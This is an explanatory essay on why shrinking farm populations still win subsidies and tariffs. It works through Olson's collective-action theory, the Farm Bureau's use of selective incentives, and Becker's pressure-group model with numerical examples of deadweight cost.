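# Collective action and the political strength of shrinking farm lobbies

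## Farm groups, farm support and the question of numbers

A farm lobby is an organization that presses a government for policies that raise farmers' incomes. Economists call these policies farm support, and they include tariffs on imports such as butter and government payments to farmers. Most rich countries have had both for generations. They kept them while farming shrank from one of the most common occupations to the work of a few percent of the population, which is odd if a group's strength in a democracy comes from its votes.

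Krueger (1996), in *Political Economy of Agricultural Policy*, asked why governments tend to tax farmers where most people farm and subsidize them where few do. The article drew on a World Bank study of 18 countries, most of them developing. Governments in the developing countries seldom taxed farmers openly. In many of these countries, a state marketing board bought the crop and paid growers less than it was worth abroad. By the early 1980s, Ghana's official cocoa price, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to 2 percent of its level at independence, and many growers no longer bothered to pick the beans. Governments also hurt farmers through policies that were not aimed at them. Tariffs on manufactured goods raised the price of what farmers bought, and an overvalued currency cut what their exports earned. In almost every country and year of the study, these indirect measures cost farmers more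 than the direct ones did. Spending on rural roads, schools and irrigation fell far short of making up for farmers' losses.

The pattern has exceptions, and some matter for the argument about numbers. The governments that taxed export crops usually protected crops that competed with imports. Colombia kept its rice price well above the world level while it imported rice. Once it became a net exporter, the protection disappeared and the government began to hold the price down. Whether a crop is imported or exported therefore also affects how governments treat it. Because this can change at the same time as the number of growers, the effect of numbers alone is hard to isolate. Some governments still tax farmers. According to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025), a survey of 54 countries by an intergovernmental body of mostly rich states, policies that hold down farm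 prices cost producers $179 billion a year in 2022–24, mainly in India and Argentina.

### American farmers, then and now

The number of farms in the United States peaked at 6.8 million in 1935, according to *Farming and Farm Income* (2026), a collection of charts from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The same charts show that the farm share of the population had already fallen from 39 percent in 1900 to 25 percent in 1930. It then fell to 17 percent in 1945, 5 percent in 1970 and about 1 percent at the start of this century.

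The latest full count, USDA NASS's *2022 Census of Agriculture Data Release* (2024), lists 1,900,487 farms and 3,374,044 producers, the people who make decisions on farms. Producers are again about 1 percent of the population, even under a broad definition that counts any place as a farm if it sold, or would normally have sold, at least $1,000 of farm products in the year. Some 679,000 farms had sales below $2,500 and together accounted for $0.3 billion of a total output of $543.1 billion. About 105,000 farms had sales of at least $1 million and accounted for 78 percent of the total.

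Low incomes explain farm support less well than they may seem to. USDA ERS reports that the median farm household had an income of $102,748 in 2024, compared with $83,730 for all American households. Most small farms belong to families that earn most of their income elsewhere. A policy that raises a crop's price benefits growers in proportion to how much they sell, so the largest growers gain the most, as Krueger points out.

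*Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Keith Good, 2026) reports the department's December 2, 2026 forecast that direct government payments would total $43.6 billion for the year, up 51.1 percent from 2025 after inflation. That is about 30 percent of forecast net farm income. One year is a poor guide because payments vary widely; they were $57.7 billion in 2020 and $10.7 billion in 2024. Direct payments are also only part of farm support. USDA ERS's *Farm Sector Income Forecast* explains that the measure excludes government loans and the money farmers receive from federal crop insurance. It also excludes the extra money shoppers pay when policy raises food prices.

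### The kinds of farm support and who pays for them

A tariff is a tax on imports. It makes foreign wheat more expensive, which lets domestic growers charge more too. Buyers pay the higher price for both, and the treasury collects the tax on the imports.

An import quota caps the quantity that may enter the country. Buyers again pay a higher price, but the extra money on imports goes to whoever holds the right to sell them. Gardner (1986), in *Farm Commodity Programs as Income Transfers*, reports that in the summer of 1985 a pound of sugar cost 21 cents in New York and 3 cents on the world market. The American sugar program cost consumers about $3 billion a year. The US government gave the import rights to exporting countries for free, so foreign sellers kept several hundred million dollars that a tariff would have brought to the treasury.

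Under a price support, the government sets a minimum price for a product and then has to maintain it. It can do this by buying whatever does not sell at that price. By the 1980s the government was buying about a tenth of American milk output every year, in the form of butter, cheese and powdered milk. Consumers paid higher prices for milk, and taxpayers paid for the surplus, which cost $2.6 billion in 1982. Alternatively, the government can limit how much farmers may sell, as it did with marketing quotas for tobacco and peanuts. These quotas cost consumers around $1 billion a year and the government very little.

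A direct payment goes from the treasury to the farmer, and taxpayers bear the full cost. Under the American deficiency payments of the 1980s, the law set a target price, and the government paid farmers the difference when the market price fell below it. With a target of $4 a bushel and a market price of $3, the grower received $1 from the government for each eligible bushel, while the miller still bought at $3. A decoupled payment does not depend on what or how much the farmer currently produces. A landowner might receive it based on acreage planted decades ago.

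Subsidized insurance compensates farmers for a bad harvest or a fall in revenue. The government pays part of the premium with taxpayers' money, and farmers pay the rest.

The cost of farm support can shift between consumers and taxpayers while farmers receive much the same. The American farm law of 1985 lowered the prices at which the government supported crops but froze the target prices. Gardner expected grain prices to fall for users, perhaps by as much as 20 percent, and the yearly cost to the budget to rise from about $12 billion to $20 billion. This moved part of the cost from food buyers to taxpayers, who are largely the same people but see it in their taxes rather than in food prices. The OECD finds a fairly even split across the 54 countries it surveys. Of the $624 billion a year in support to individual producers, $334 billion came through higher prices and $290 billion through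 budgets.

### The nominal rate of assistance

Comparing a sugar quota with a wheat payment requires a common measure. Researchers usually use the nominal rate of assistance, the percentage by which policy raises farmers' gross returns above what they would be without it. *Political Economy of Public Policies* (Anderson, Rausser and Swinnen, 2013) uses a World Bank database that contains these rates for 75 farm products in 82 countries, with some series beginning in 1955.

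Suppose wheat sells for $200 a tonne on the world market and a tariff lifts the domestic price to $250. The rate is

100 × (250 − 200) / 200 = 25 percent.

If the government also subsidizes fertilizer, and the subsidy is worth $10 for each tonne of wheat, the rate rises to 30 percent. If it taxes exports instead and the domestic price drops to $150, the rate is −25 percent, meaning that policy is taxing the grower. The sugar prices of 1985 would give a rate of 600 percent, as much because the world price was very low as because of the quota. Decoupled payments are usually reported separately because in principle they do not affect what farmers choose to grow. The OECD's measure divides by what farmers receive, which makes the rate for the tariff in the example 20 percent instead of 25, so figures from the two sources are not directly comparable.

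A rate for farming alone misses the indirect taxes that Krueger found so important. Anderson and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative rate, which sets assistance to farming against assistance to the other industries that trade internationally:

relative rate = 100 × [(100 + farm rate) / (100 + nonfarm rate) − 1].

Even if a country neither taxes nor supports its farmers, protecting its factories at a rate of 50 percent makes the relative rate 100 × (100/150 − 1), or about −33 percent. The protection lowers farm prices by about a third relative to the prices of manufactured goods.

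South Korea's relative rate rose from an average of −13 percent in the 1960s to 42 percent in the 1970s and 180 percent in the 1990s. Taiwan's rate also turned positive in the early 1970s, but it rose more slowly. Both were getting rich quickly, and Korea was becoming a large importer of food, so the figures alone are not enough to establish whether support rose because farmers became fewer.

### Collective goods and free riding

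If a lobby persuades the government to raise the support price of milk, every dairy farmer sells at the new price, including those who gave the lobby no money. A benefit that everyone in a group receives, whether or not they helped to obtain it, is called a collective good. Receiving the benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding.

Suppose there are 20,000 dairy farmers, and a $2 million campaign would raise each farmer's income by $1,000 a year. Split evenly, the campaign would cost each of them $100, and all would be far better off for having paid. But each farmer does better to keep the $100, whatever the others do. If the others pay, the campaign goes ahead with $1,999,900 and almost certainly does as well. If they don't, $100 achieves nothing. When all 20,000 reason like this, there is no campaign, and each loses $1,000 a year by saving $100. This can happen even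 if the farmers are all intelligent, well informed and in agreement about the price of milk. Gardner remarks that the collective action may be as simple as jointly hiring a lobbyist.

The people who pay for farm support face the same problem to a greater degree. A lower sugar price would also be a collective good, shared by everyone who eats sugar. The sugar quota cost $3 billion in 1985, or roughly $13 per American, which gave each person little reason to join a campaign against it.

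### What "small" can mean

In the literature on farm lobbies, the claim that small groups do well in politics has at least three meanings, depending on what "small" refers to, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

A group can be small in the sense that it has few members. This is the sense that matters for free riding, because the number of people or firms in the group determines how much difference one member's contribution makes, whatever the size of the country. If 2 percent of people farm in both a country of 5 million and a country of 300 million, the first has 100,000 farmers to organize and the second has 6 million.

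A group with a small share of the voters has fewer votes to offer a politician, but the cost of helping it is spread among more people. The American farm population in 1984 was below 3 percent of the total. Even after adding hired laborers, retired farmers and their families, Gardner estimated that about 90 percent of the electorate had to put up with programs that lowered their real incomes.

A group can also be a small share of the economy. American farm output in 2022 equaled about 2 percent of gross domestic product, and farmers themselves added less than that, because the total includes the feed, seed and fertilizer they bought. A group's share of output need not follow its number of members. The 679,000 smallest American farms are more than a third of the country's farms but produce less than a thousandth of its farm output. The gap between votes and output could be even wider in an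 AI-run economy, where AI systems do most of the work and make most economic decisions, since people might cast every vote and produce very little.

American farmers today make up a small share of voters and of the economy. But there are close to two million farms, which is a lot to organize, so a theory about groups with few members does not obviously apply to them. It may apply better to the growers of a single crop.

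### Four explanations

The American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups organize easily, while large ones have to offer their members some private reward for joining. Gary Becker, also an American economist, treated politics as a contest between pressure groups, in which a small group meets less resistance because supporting it costs everyone else little. Another view is that the lobbies matter less than they appear to, because politicians have their own reasons to help a declining sector and will do it unasked. The last explanation is that governments built, or helped to build, the farm organizations, and the lobbying came afterwards.

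## Olson's view that small groups organize easily and large ones need private rewards

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest, such as farmers, will not necessarily organize to pursue it, even if they are all rational and would all gain from success. Most American political scientists in the middle of the twentieth century had taken it for granted that they would. In Olson's view, a small group can often organize on its members' self-interest alone, but free riding prevents a large group from organizing unless someone forces its members to contribute or gives them a private reason to do so.

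Olson's argument starts from something economists already accepted about markets. Wheat growers could all get a higher price if they all planted less, but a grower who plants less alone loses income and barely changes the price. So each grower plants as much as is profitable, and the price falls for everyone. Paying for a lobbyist is the same kind of decision, and Olson saw no reason to expect people to behave differently in politics.

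Fear that the lobby will collapse gives a farmer no reason to keep paying if the lobby is large, because one farmer's departure does not noticeably raise the burden on the other members and so does not lead them to quit. Olson argued that loyalty would not be enough either, since no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, despite the patriotism it can draw on. That comparison supports his argument less than he wanted, because a state needs a large part of its citizens' income, while a lobby might get by on a few dollars a year from each member, an amount people do give to causes they like.

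### When one member will pay for everyone

Let *V* be the gain to the whole group from a collective good, *C* the cost of getting it, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one particular member. That member will pay the entire cost alone if

*F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C* / *V*.

Suppose a campaign for a tariff costs $1 million and brings the producers $100 million in equal shares. *C* / *V* is then 1 percent, so any producer who gets more than 1 percent of the gain has reason to pay the whole bill. If there are 50 producers, each gets $2 million, or 2 percent, and would come out $1 million ahead even after paying for the whole campaign. If there are 10,000, each gets only $10,000, so none has reason to pay for it alone, even though the group as a whole would still gain $99 million after the cost of the campaign, just as the 50 would.

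Unequal shares make it easier for a group to act. If one of the 10,000 producers is a company with 5 percent of the industry's sales, it stands to gain $5 million and will pay for the whole campaign. The other 9,999 then share $95 million and contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgment by the word. Trade associations may work this way. Elsewhere in the book, to show that their real support comes from fewer firms than one would expect, he cited the political scientist V. O. Key's finding that in almost half of them a handful of members paid nearly 50 percent of the costs. This fits the argument about large members but does not prove it, because those members may also have had half the sales.

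American farming is also very unequal, but not nearly unequal enough for this to work. The roughly 105,000 largest farms in the 2022 census produced 78 percent of output, an average of less than a thousandth of one percent each. If a policy benefited farms in proportion to their sales, lobbying for it would have to return about 135,000 times its cost before an average farm in this group would pay for it alone.

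Even when a group gets a lobbying campaign, the campaign will usually be too small. Suppose the first $1 million of lobbying brings the industry $100 million, the second adds $60 million, the third $30 million and the fourth $10 million. Each million brings the industry as a whole far more than it costs. But one of 50 equal producers receives only 2 percent of each addition, or $2 million, $1.2 million, $600,000 and $200,000, so it stops paying after the second. In general, a member acting alone stops when its share, *F*, of the group's extra gain no longer covers the extra cost, while the group would do best to continue until the entire extra gain no longer covers it.

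A company with a 5 percent share would go on to spend the third million, because its part of that $30 million is $1.5 million. The smaller producers then have more lobbying than they would have bought themselves, so they buy none. The group can reach the best amount of lobbying only if its members agree to split each additional dollar of cost in the same proportions as the benefit.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

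Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay for it alone. The 50 producers are such a group, so they will probably get their tariff, but each might hold back in the hope that one of the other 49 will pay. Olson thought it unlikely that all of them would keep making that mistake forever.

In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for each to notice whether another is contributing. With 150 producers, each would gain about $667,000 from the tariff. Two of them could put up $500,000 each and both come out ahead, and each would know that the campaign would fail if either backed out. They may well reach a deal, or they may spend years arguing about which two should pay. Olson's theory makes no definite prediction for groups of this kind.

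The 10,000 producers are a latent group, meaning one so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. In principle, 101 of them could split the cost of the campaign and each come out $99 ahead. But somebody has to find them, get them to agree and keep each of them from holding out in the hope that someone else will take their place. A day's travel to the first meeting could use up the $99. In Olson's argument, this is a separate disadvantage of size, in addition to the small share that each member receives, because an agreement costs more to make when it needs more people.

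Olson gave no number at which a group becomes latent, because the threshold depends on how unequal the members are, how valuable the good is and how much they know about each other's contributions. That makes the theory harder to test, since one can always decide afterwards that a group that organized must have been small in the relevant sense. Olson refused to define small groups as the ones that succeed, because nothing could then have counted against the theory.

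The claim that larger groups are less able to obtain what their members want is called the group-size paradox. The example above may overstate this effect, because it keeps the total gain at $100 million however many producers there are, and not every collective good works that way.

In 1965, Olson applied the small-group argument to business, because an industry often consists of a few dozen firms. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He classed farmers as a large group, along with workers and consumers. He thought this was true even of farmers who grew the same crop, because almost any branch of farming involves thousands of people. He did not say that farm lobbies grew strong because farmers became few. American farmers nevertheless had well-funded national lobbies, so Olson needed a different explanation for them.

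### Lobbying as a by-product

The explanation is that large lobbies attract members with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual joins or contributes. A higher milk price goes to every dairy farmer, but an organization can refuse to sell a cheap insurance policy to a farmer who has not paid the dues. If the policy is worth more to the farmer than the dues cost, the farmer will join, even with no interest in politics. The organization can then use its money and members for lobbying. According to Olson's by-product theory, all large economic lobbies get their strength this way, from selling or providing something other than lobbying or from some power to make membership compulsory.

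An obvious problem for the theory is where the money for lobbying comes from. If the insurance policy has to cover its own costs and pay for a lobbyist, a rival company without a lobbyist can sell the same policy for less. Olson admitted that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have no money left for lobbying. It needs an advantage over its rivals, such as a degree of monopoly or favorable tax treatment, and its own lobbyists may have won the tax treatment.

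The early history of American farm organizations fits the claim that numbers are not enough. Farmers were the largest group in the country throughout its early history, but they had no lasting and significant lobby until after the Civil War. The Grange, founded in 1867, spread across the plains within a few years but was insignificant by the 1880s, surviving mainly as a social organization. The Farmers' Alliances, the Agricultural Wheel, the Brothers of Freedom and many others collapsed within a few years of being founded. Farmers sometimes organized very fast, which a strict reading of the theory does not allow for, but they could not keep the organizations alive.

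The main exception was the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national body formed in 1919 from county associations that had grown up around a government farm education program. Members got priority access to the program's advisers. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the federation had helped to create a powerful "farm bloc" and pass laws that were popular with farmers during that time. Olson attributed the decline to new limits on the help that advisers could give the organization, which made it easier for nonmembers to get the same advice. If farmers had been paying for political results, membership should have risen. But the 1920s were hard years for American farmers, and some may have quit just to save the dues.

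### Insurance for members only

The Illinois Farm Bureau developed its own private reward, a group of businesses that sold farmers insurance, fuel and other supplies and marketed their crops. Donald Kirkpatrick, the state organization's general counsel, designed them. The lobbying organization held all the voting stock in these businesses, whereas an ordinary cooperative belongs to its customers. Olson quotes an official pamphlet that described the insurance companies as "forever under the direction of the parent organization."

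The casualty insurance companies would not sell a policy to anyone who refused to join the Farm Bureau. The supply and marketing cooperatives dealt with everybody, but they generally paid patronage dividends only to members. These dividends are a share of a cooperative's earnings, returned to customers according to how much business they did with it. For many farmers the dividends far exceeded the Farm Bureau's dues, so staying out of the lobby cost them money. By 1951 the Illinois supply company and its local affiliates had paid more than $41.5 million in patronage dividends.

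The best evidence that this worked is a comparison with Iowa, the most similar farm state. In 1925 the Illinois organization had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's. By 1933 it had twice as many, and its lead was even bigger in 1938. National farm policies and the depression can't easily explain the difference, since both states faced them. But this compares only two states, and the Illinois organization may have been better run in other ways.

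Farm Bureaus elsewhere copied the Illinois businesses, and national membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to 444,000 in 1940, 828,000 in 1944 and 1,275,000 in 1947. It stayed above 1.5 million from 1953 on. Olson argued that the growth followed the spread of the businesses and could not have come from support for the Farm Bureau's politics, since some of the fastest growth came when polls and elections suggested that farmers disagreed with its policies.

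The national figures are weaker evidence than the comparison with Iowa, because much else changed in those twenty years. Federal farm programs began in 1933, and at first the government ran them through the same advisers who had close ties to the Farm Bureau. Olson himself thought this arrangement had brought in members. Some members also weren't farmers. One of the Illinois insurers had 337,000 policies in force, far more than there were farmers in the state. Olson based much of this account on several hundred interviews with leaders and members of farm organizations. The federation's research director read a draft and considered parts of it mistaken or misleading.

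Membership rose while the number of American farms was beginning its long fall. The fall is unlikely to explain the rise, because even a loss of two million farms would have left several million, and one farmer's dues make no more difference among four million farmers than among six million.

The history of the Farmers Union, an older and smaller organization, is similar. The union started in Texas in 1902, built up a large membership in the South and lost it after the First World War. From the late 1930s it had a stable base on the Great Plains, where it arranged for farm cooperatives to deduct its dues from farmers' patronage dividends, a practice called a check-off. The cooperatives also normally put 5 percent of their earnings into an "Educational Fund" that the union spent on lobbying and recruitment. A farmer could thus belong to the union, and help pay for its lobbyists, by buying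 supplies at the local cooperative.

The by-product theory explains how a lobby gets money and members, but not what it asks for. Members who join for the insurance have little reason to leave when the leaders take a position they dislike, and Olson suggested that this was why many lobbies hold views their members do not share. Showing that the lobbies raised the price of wheat would also require evidence that their money and members changed what Congress did, which membership figures don't provide.

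### The National Farmers Organization as a test

The National Farmers Organization, which was new and small when Olson was writing, tried to do without private rewards. It advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car," a criticism of the Farm Bureau. It organized "holding actions," strikes in which farmers kept their products off the market to raise prices. The strikes failed, and the organization had great trouble finding members.

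Olson treated the organization as a test of his theory. If it kept farm prices up by getting farmers to withhold output, without violence or other selective incentives, that "would tend to refute the theory offered here." Twenty years later, in *Space, Agriculture, and Organization*, an address to agricultural economists, he reported that every such attempt had failed.

Olson was fair to say in advance what would count against his theory, but the theory was very likely to pass this test. Refusing to pay for a lobbyist saves a farmer only a small amount in dues, while selling during a strike earns him the higher price created by other farmers' sacrifice. The more the strike succeeds, the more he gains by breaking it. His sales also take business from the strikers, whereas a farmer who benefits from a tariff without paying for the lobbying takes nothing from the others. Olson made this distinction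 himself when he explained why firms welcome newcomers to their lobby but not to their market. So the strikes could have failed even if farmers were willing to pay dues to a lobby. The organization's trouble finding members is closer to a real test, and the result was what Olson expected, although a young organization with a string of failed strikes might have struggled to recruit for other reasons.

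In an appendix added in 1971, Olson qualified the theory in another way. He accepted a reviewer's point that politicians may pass laws for a group with no lobby, simply to win its votes. Voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the effect of one ballot, so free riding is much less of an obstacle in elections. He still thought it mattered a good deal whether a group was organized. The appendix also discussed the political entrepreneur, someone who sets up a lobby for personal benefit. For a large group, Olson wrote, such a person is "above all an innovator with selective incentives," which describes Kirkpatrick well.

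### Distance, roads and schools

The 1965 book was almost entirely about the United States. It did not explain why governments in poor countries tended to tax farmers while those in rich countries supported them, even though farmers are a latent group in both. Olson took up this question in the 1985 address. He began by granting that the pattern was a paradox, because a larger group has more votes and, even without elections, more physical force.

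Later writers have often credited him with the simple answer that farmers found it easier to organize once there were fewer of them. In the address, he instead starts from the amount of land that farming needs. In the United States, farming, ranching and forestry together used more than 95 percent of the area used by the whole economy, while farming brought in less than 5 percent of national income.

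Land on that scale keeps farms small and numerous. A factory manager can watch a thousand workers under one roof, but in many kinds of crop farming a supervisor with ten workers may have ten square miles to look after. Weather and soil also vary from field to field, so someone on the spot has to decide how to respond. Olson pointed to the "bonanza farms" that rich American families set up in the nineteenth century on land granted to the railroads. These farms could not compete with homesteaders, and their owners gave them up. As a result, tens or hundreds of thousands of farms produce each major crop even in a rich country, and the farm population can shrink a great deal and still be a latent group.

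Distance also limits what farmers can do once they have organized. Factory strikers can spot strikebreakers by watching the gates, but a farmers' strike would need a picket line around the countryside. Unlike some manufacturers and unions, farmers therefore can't keep prices up by themselves. Olson used this to explain figures that the economist T. W. Schultz had published in 1945. Between 1929 and 1932, American industrial production fell by nearly half and farm output by little more than 3 percent. The prices farmers received fell by more than half, while the prices they paid fell by only about a fifth. Farmers who wanted prices that stayed up in a slump had to get them from the government.

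Scattered people become easier to organize as a country develops. Olson thought lasting organization among farmers was normally impossible where roads were bad, few people could read and there were no telephones, while a few manufacturers in the capital could meet over dinner. Political upheaval also destroys organizations that took many years to build. With better transport, communication and schooling and a stable government, farmers eventually organize too and begin to receive tariffs and subsidies, as some industries already do. Even then, selective incentives remain necessary. Olson held that most members of the big American farm organizations belonged because cooperatives deducted their dues or insurers added them to their premiums.

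This account makes several predictions that the 1965 book does not. Farm support should rise as roads and schools reach the countryside, even if the number of farmers stays the same. It should be low in countries that have recently had a revolution or an occupation. And a poor country should favor its farmers if a few families own most of the land, because a group that small can organize without good roads. Olson cited Prussia and some Latin American countries in the nineteenth century as examples. Britain's Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain until the 1840s, are a weaker example than they appear. Olson argued that they had little effect on prices before about 1815, because until the 1770s Britain did not import grain in a typical year. They became valuable to landowners when industry and population grew and the country became a large importer, and urban interests then got rid of them.

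Japan is an awkward case for the prediction about upheaval. Olson believed that dictatorship and then the occupation after the Second World War had eliminated or transformed most Japanese lobbies, yet by 1985 Japan was among the countries that protected farming most heavily. The lobbies may have had enough time to rebuild in the decades between. But Olson did not say how long rebuilding should take, so it is hard to know which countries would count as evidence against his prediction.

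The prediction about roads and schools is hard to test for a different reason, which is that countries with few farmers also tend to be richer, with better roads and more schooling. The address cites a statistical study by Masayoshi Honma and Yujiro Hayami, which found that the major industrial countries protected farming more as the share of farmers in the population fell. This seems to favor an explanation based on numbers, but the same pattern would appear if Olson were right about communication. South Korea and Taiwan don't settle the question either, because every factor in his argument changed there within a few decades. A better test would be a country whose farmers got telephones and schools well before they began to leave the land, or well after.

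Olson observed that Japan and most of Western Europe protected farming far more than many of their main manufacturing industries, although the manufacturers had fewer firms to bring together and had organized first. Olson (1990), in *Agricultural Exploitation and Subsidization*, attributed the largest subsidies to a shortage of good land. A country that imports much of its food can support its farmers through tariffs, which shoppers notice less than taxpayers notice a payment from the treasury. This explanation is plausible and fits Krueger's example of Colombia, which protected rice only while it imported it. But a tariff on imported cars or cloth is just as hard to notice. Easier communication can explain how farmers came to be among the groups that governments support, but not why they so often did better than industries that had been organized for longer.

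## Becker's view that small groups are cheap to support

Gary Becker gave more attention to the people who pay for subsidies. If farmers are 2 percent of the population, a generous subsidy for each of them costs everyone else very little, and people seldom fight hard over small sums. Becker (2008), in *Farm Subsidies and Farm Taxes*, used this to explain why rich countries subsidize farmers and poor ones tax them. Where most people farm, a generous subsidy for every farmer would cost each townsperson a great deal, while a small tax on each farmer can pay for a large subsidy to each townsperson.

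Becker developed the model behind this argument in two articles, *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) and *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs* (Becker, 1985). A pressure group is a set of people with a shared interest who use time, money or votes to change policy.

### How pressure becomes policy

The simplest version has two groups, farmers who receive a subsidy and taxpayers who pay for it. (Food buyers take the taxpayers' place when support comes through higher prices.) In simplified notation, let *n* be the number of farmers and *S* the subsidy to each, and let *m* be the number of taxpayers and *T* the tax on each. The money paid out has to equal the money collected:

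*n* × *S* = *m* × *T*, or equivalently *T* = (*n* / *m*) × *S*.

The farmers' gain is smaller than the taxpayers' loss, because taxes and subsidies change what people do. Economists call the difference the deadweight cost. Bullock (2008), in *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium*, gives figures for an invented crop that sells for $2.60 a unit without government intervention. With a subsidy of $1 a unit, farmers receive $3, buyers pay $2 and output rises from 130 units to 170. The subsidy costs taxpayers $170, while buyers gain $90 from the lower price and farmers gain $60. The remaining $20 is lost because the 40 extra units cost $112 to grow and are worth only $92 to buyers.

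Each group produces pressure by spending. If every farmer contributes an amount *a*, the farmers' pressure is

*P* = *P*(*n* × *a*, *n*).

Pressure rises with total spending, *n* × *a*. For a given total, it falls as the number of members rises, because a larger group spends more of its resources keeping members from free riding. Olson's free-rider problem therefore appears in the model as a cost of producing pressure. Taxpayers produce their own pressure, *Q*, in the same way.

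An influence function then turns the two pressures into a policy:

*n* × *S* = *I*(*P*, *Q*, *n* / *m*, *x*).

More pressure from farmers raises the transfer, and more pressure from taxpayers lowers it. The relative size of the groups also has its own effect, for instance through votes, and *x* stands for everything else that matters. Since one group's gain is the other's loss, a group only has to control free riding better than its opponents do. Hagedorn (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Particularities on Agricultural Policy*, concluded that explaining farm support requires comparing farmers with the people who might want a cheaper policy, not just studying the farm lobby.

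Each group chooses its spending while taking the other's as given. Farmers raise *a* until the last dollar each farmer spends brings back one dollar of extra income, and taxpayers spend until their last dollar saves them one dollar of tax and deadweight cost. In equilibrium, neither group can gain by changing its spending alone.

Bullock calculated such an equilibrium for the invented crop. Farmers spend $50.15 on politics and taxpayers, who are also the consumers, spend $41.27. The resulting subsidy of about 61 cents a unit gives farmers $34.55 and costs taxpayers $41.93. Farmers therefore spend more than they gain from the subsidy, but if they stopped, the taxpayers' unopposed pressure would lead to a tax on farmers. Both groups would be better off if neither could lobby.

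In this example the lobbying costs about $91 and the deadweight cost is about $7. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, criticized Becker for concluding that political redistribution is efficient while leaving out lobbying costs. Becker did write in the 1985 article that a full measure of efficiency should include them. His sense of "cheap" to support covers taxes and deadweight cost, but not the money both sides spend on lobbying.

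### Deadweight cost as a handicap for farmers

With the $1 subsidy, farmers gain $60, while everyone else loses $80 after subtracting what they save on food from what they pay in taxes. The losers therefore have more reason to oppose the policy than the farmers have to promote it. The farmers' disadvantage grows if output responds more strongly to price, as in Bullock's second example. Raising their incomes by the same $60 then takes a subsidy of about $1.28 a unit and costs everyone else $98.25. Becker's general result is that "an increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy."

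The same reasoning covers policies that do more good than harm. If research paid for by a $10 million tax adds $30 million to farm incomes, farmers have more at stake than taxpayers, and the policy has a good chance of being adopted even if it meets resistance. Becker saw this as a way to unite two views that economists usually kept apart, that government corrects market failures and that it rewards the powerful. He also expected efficient methods of support to prevail over wasteful ones.

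Deadweight cost also keeps a strong group from taking everything. In *Economic Theory and Farm Politics*, Gardner (1989) considered a possible spiral in which support makes a group richer, the group spends more on politics, and its support rises again. Gardner thought this unlikely to go on forever, because once a group receives a large part of the national income, the waste from a further transfer would cancel out whatever the group hoped to gain.

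Bullock suggested that deadweight cost may explain why governments support the prices of farm products more often than those of industrial goods. A price support for pencils would lead to an enormous number of pencils, but the supply of land limits how much farmers can grow. This could help explain why farmers did better than industries that had organized earlier, a question Olson's account left open. The argument is incomplete, because Bullock also found that a production subsidy is more wasteful when buyers take little more of a product at a lower price, and people in rich countries don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

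Researchers testing this part of the theory have to choose their measure of support carefully. When Bullock raised the supply elasticity in the Becker model from 0.85 to 1.62, the farmers' total gain fell from about $50 to $39, as Becker would expect. But the subsidy per unit rose slightly, from 59 to 61 cents, because it took a bigger subsidy to deliver each dollar to farmers. The nominal rate of assistance also measures support per unit of output, so a researcher who used it could find that support rose with deadweight cost and wrongly conclude that Becker had the effect backward.

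Some evidence from outside farming supports the taxpayers' side of the mechanism. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that countries with broad taxes and fairly flat rates had larger governments in 1973–90. They argued that people resist such taxes less because the taxes waste less. Governments that want to spend more might also choose efficient taxes for that reason, but they used wartime spending and oil shocks to argue against this explanation.

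### What happens when farmers become few

In a hypothetical society of 100 people, the government pays each farmer 100 units of money, and everyone else shares the cost equally. A tax of *T* causes each taxpayer an additional loss of 0.001 × *T*².

With 50 farmers, the government pays out 5,000, so each of the other 50 people pays 100. Each also bears a deadweight loss of 0.001 × 100² = 10. The total loss is 500, or 10 percent of the transfer.

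With 2 farmers, the government pays out 200, and each of the other 98 people pays about 2.04. The additional loss is about 0.004 per taxpayer and 0.4 in total, or about 0.2 percent of the transfer. Each farmer receives as much as before, but each taxpayer pays 98 percent less.

In general, the loss as a share of the transfer is 0.001 × *T*, and *T* rises with the ratio of farmers to everyone else.

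| Farmers out of 100 people | Total transfer | Tax on each other person | Loss as a share of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8,000 | 400 | 40% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11.1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.04 | 0.2% |

The row with 80 farmers resembles a poor country. Each of the 20 townspeople would have to pay 400 to give each farmer 100. The townspeople are the small group here, and they are cheap to support. Each farmer would pay only 25 to give each townsperson 100, and the loss would be 2.5 percent.

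The loss falls by about nine percentage points when the number of farmers drops from 50 to 10, but by less than one when it drops from 10 to 2. If deadweight cost alone determined farm support, a decline in the farm population from 3 percent to 1 percent should make little difference to it.

Becker's 2008 argument that large groups do not fight hard against small taxes goes beyond this. Taxpayers who acted as a single body would compare totals. They would lose 5,500 to give 50 farmers 5,000, and 200.4 to give 2 farmers 200, so even in the second case each dollar the farmers gain costs the taxpayers about a dollar. The low tax of 2 units per head matters on its own only if each taxpayer decides separately whether opposing it is worth the trouble. This is free riding among taxpayers, and it is close to Olson's explanation of why consumers rarely organize. Becker's informal argument is therefore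 more like Olson's than the squared-tax example is.

The example may also favor small groups more than real farm policy does, because it treats the farm subsidy as the only thing people pay taxes for. If each person already pays 100 units for schools and roads, each unit of farm tax added on top is more wasteful. The added loss then falls from 30 percent of the transfer with 50 farmers to about 20 percent with 2. Farmers still become cheaper to support as their number falls, but by much less. The original figures fit a tariff on a previously untaxed product better than a payment from the treasury.

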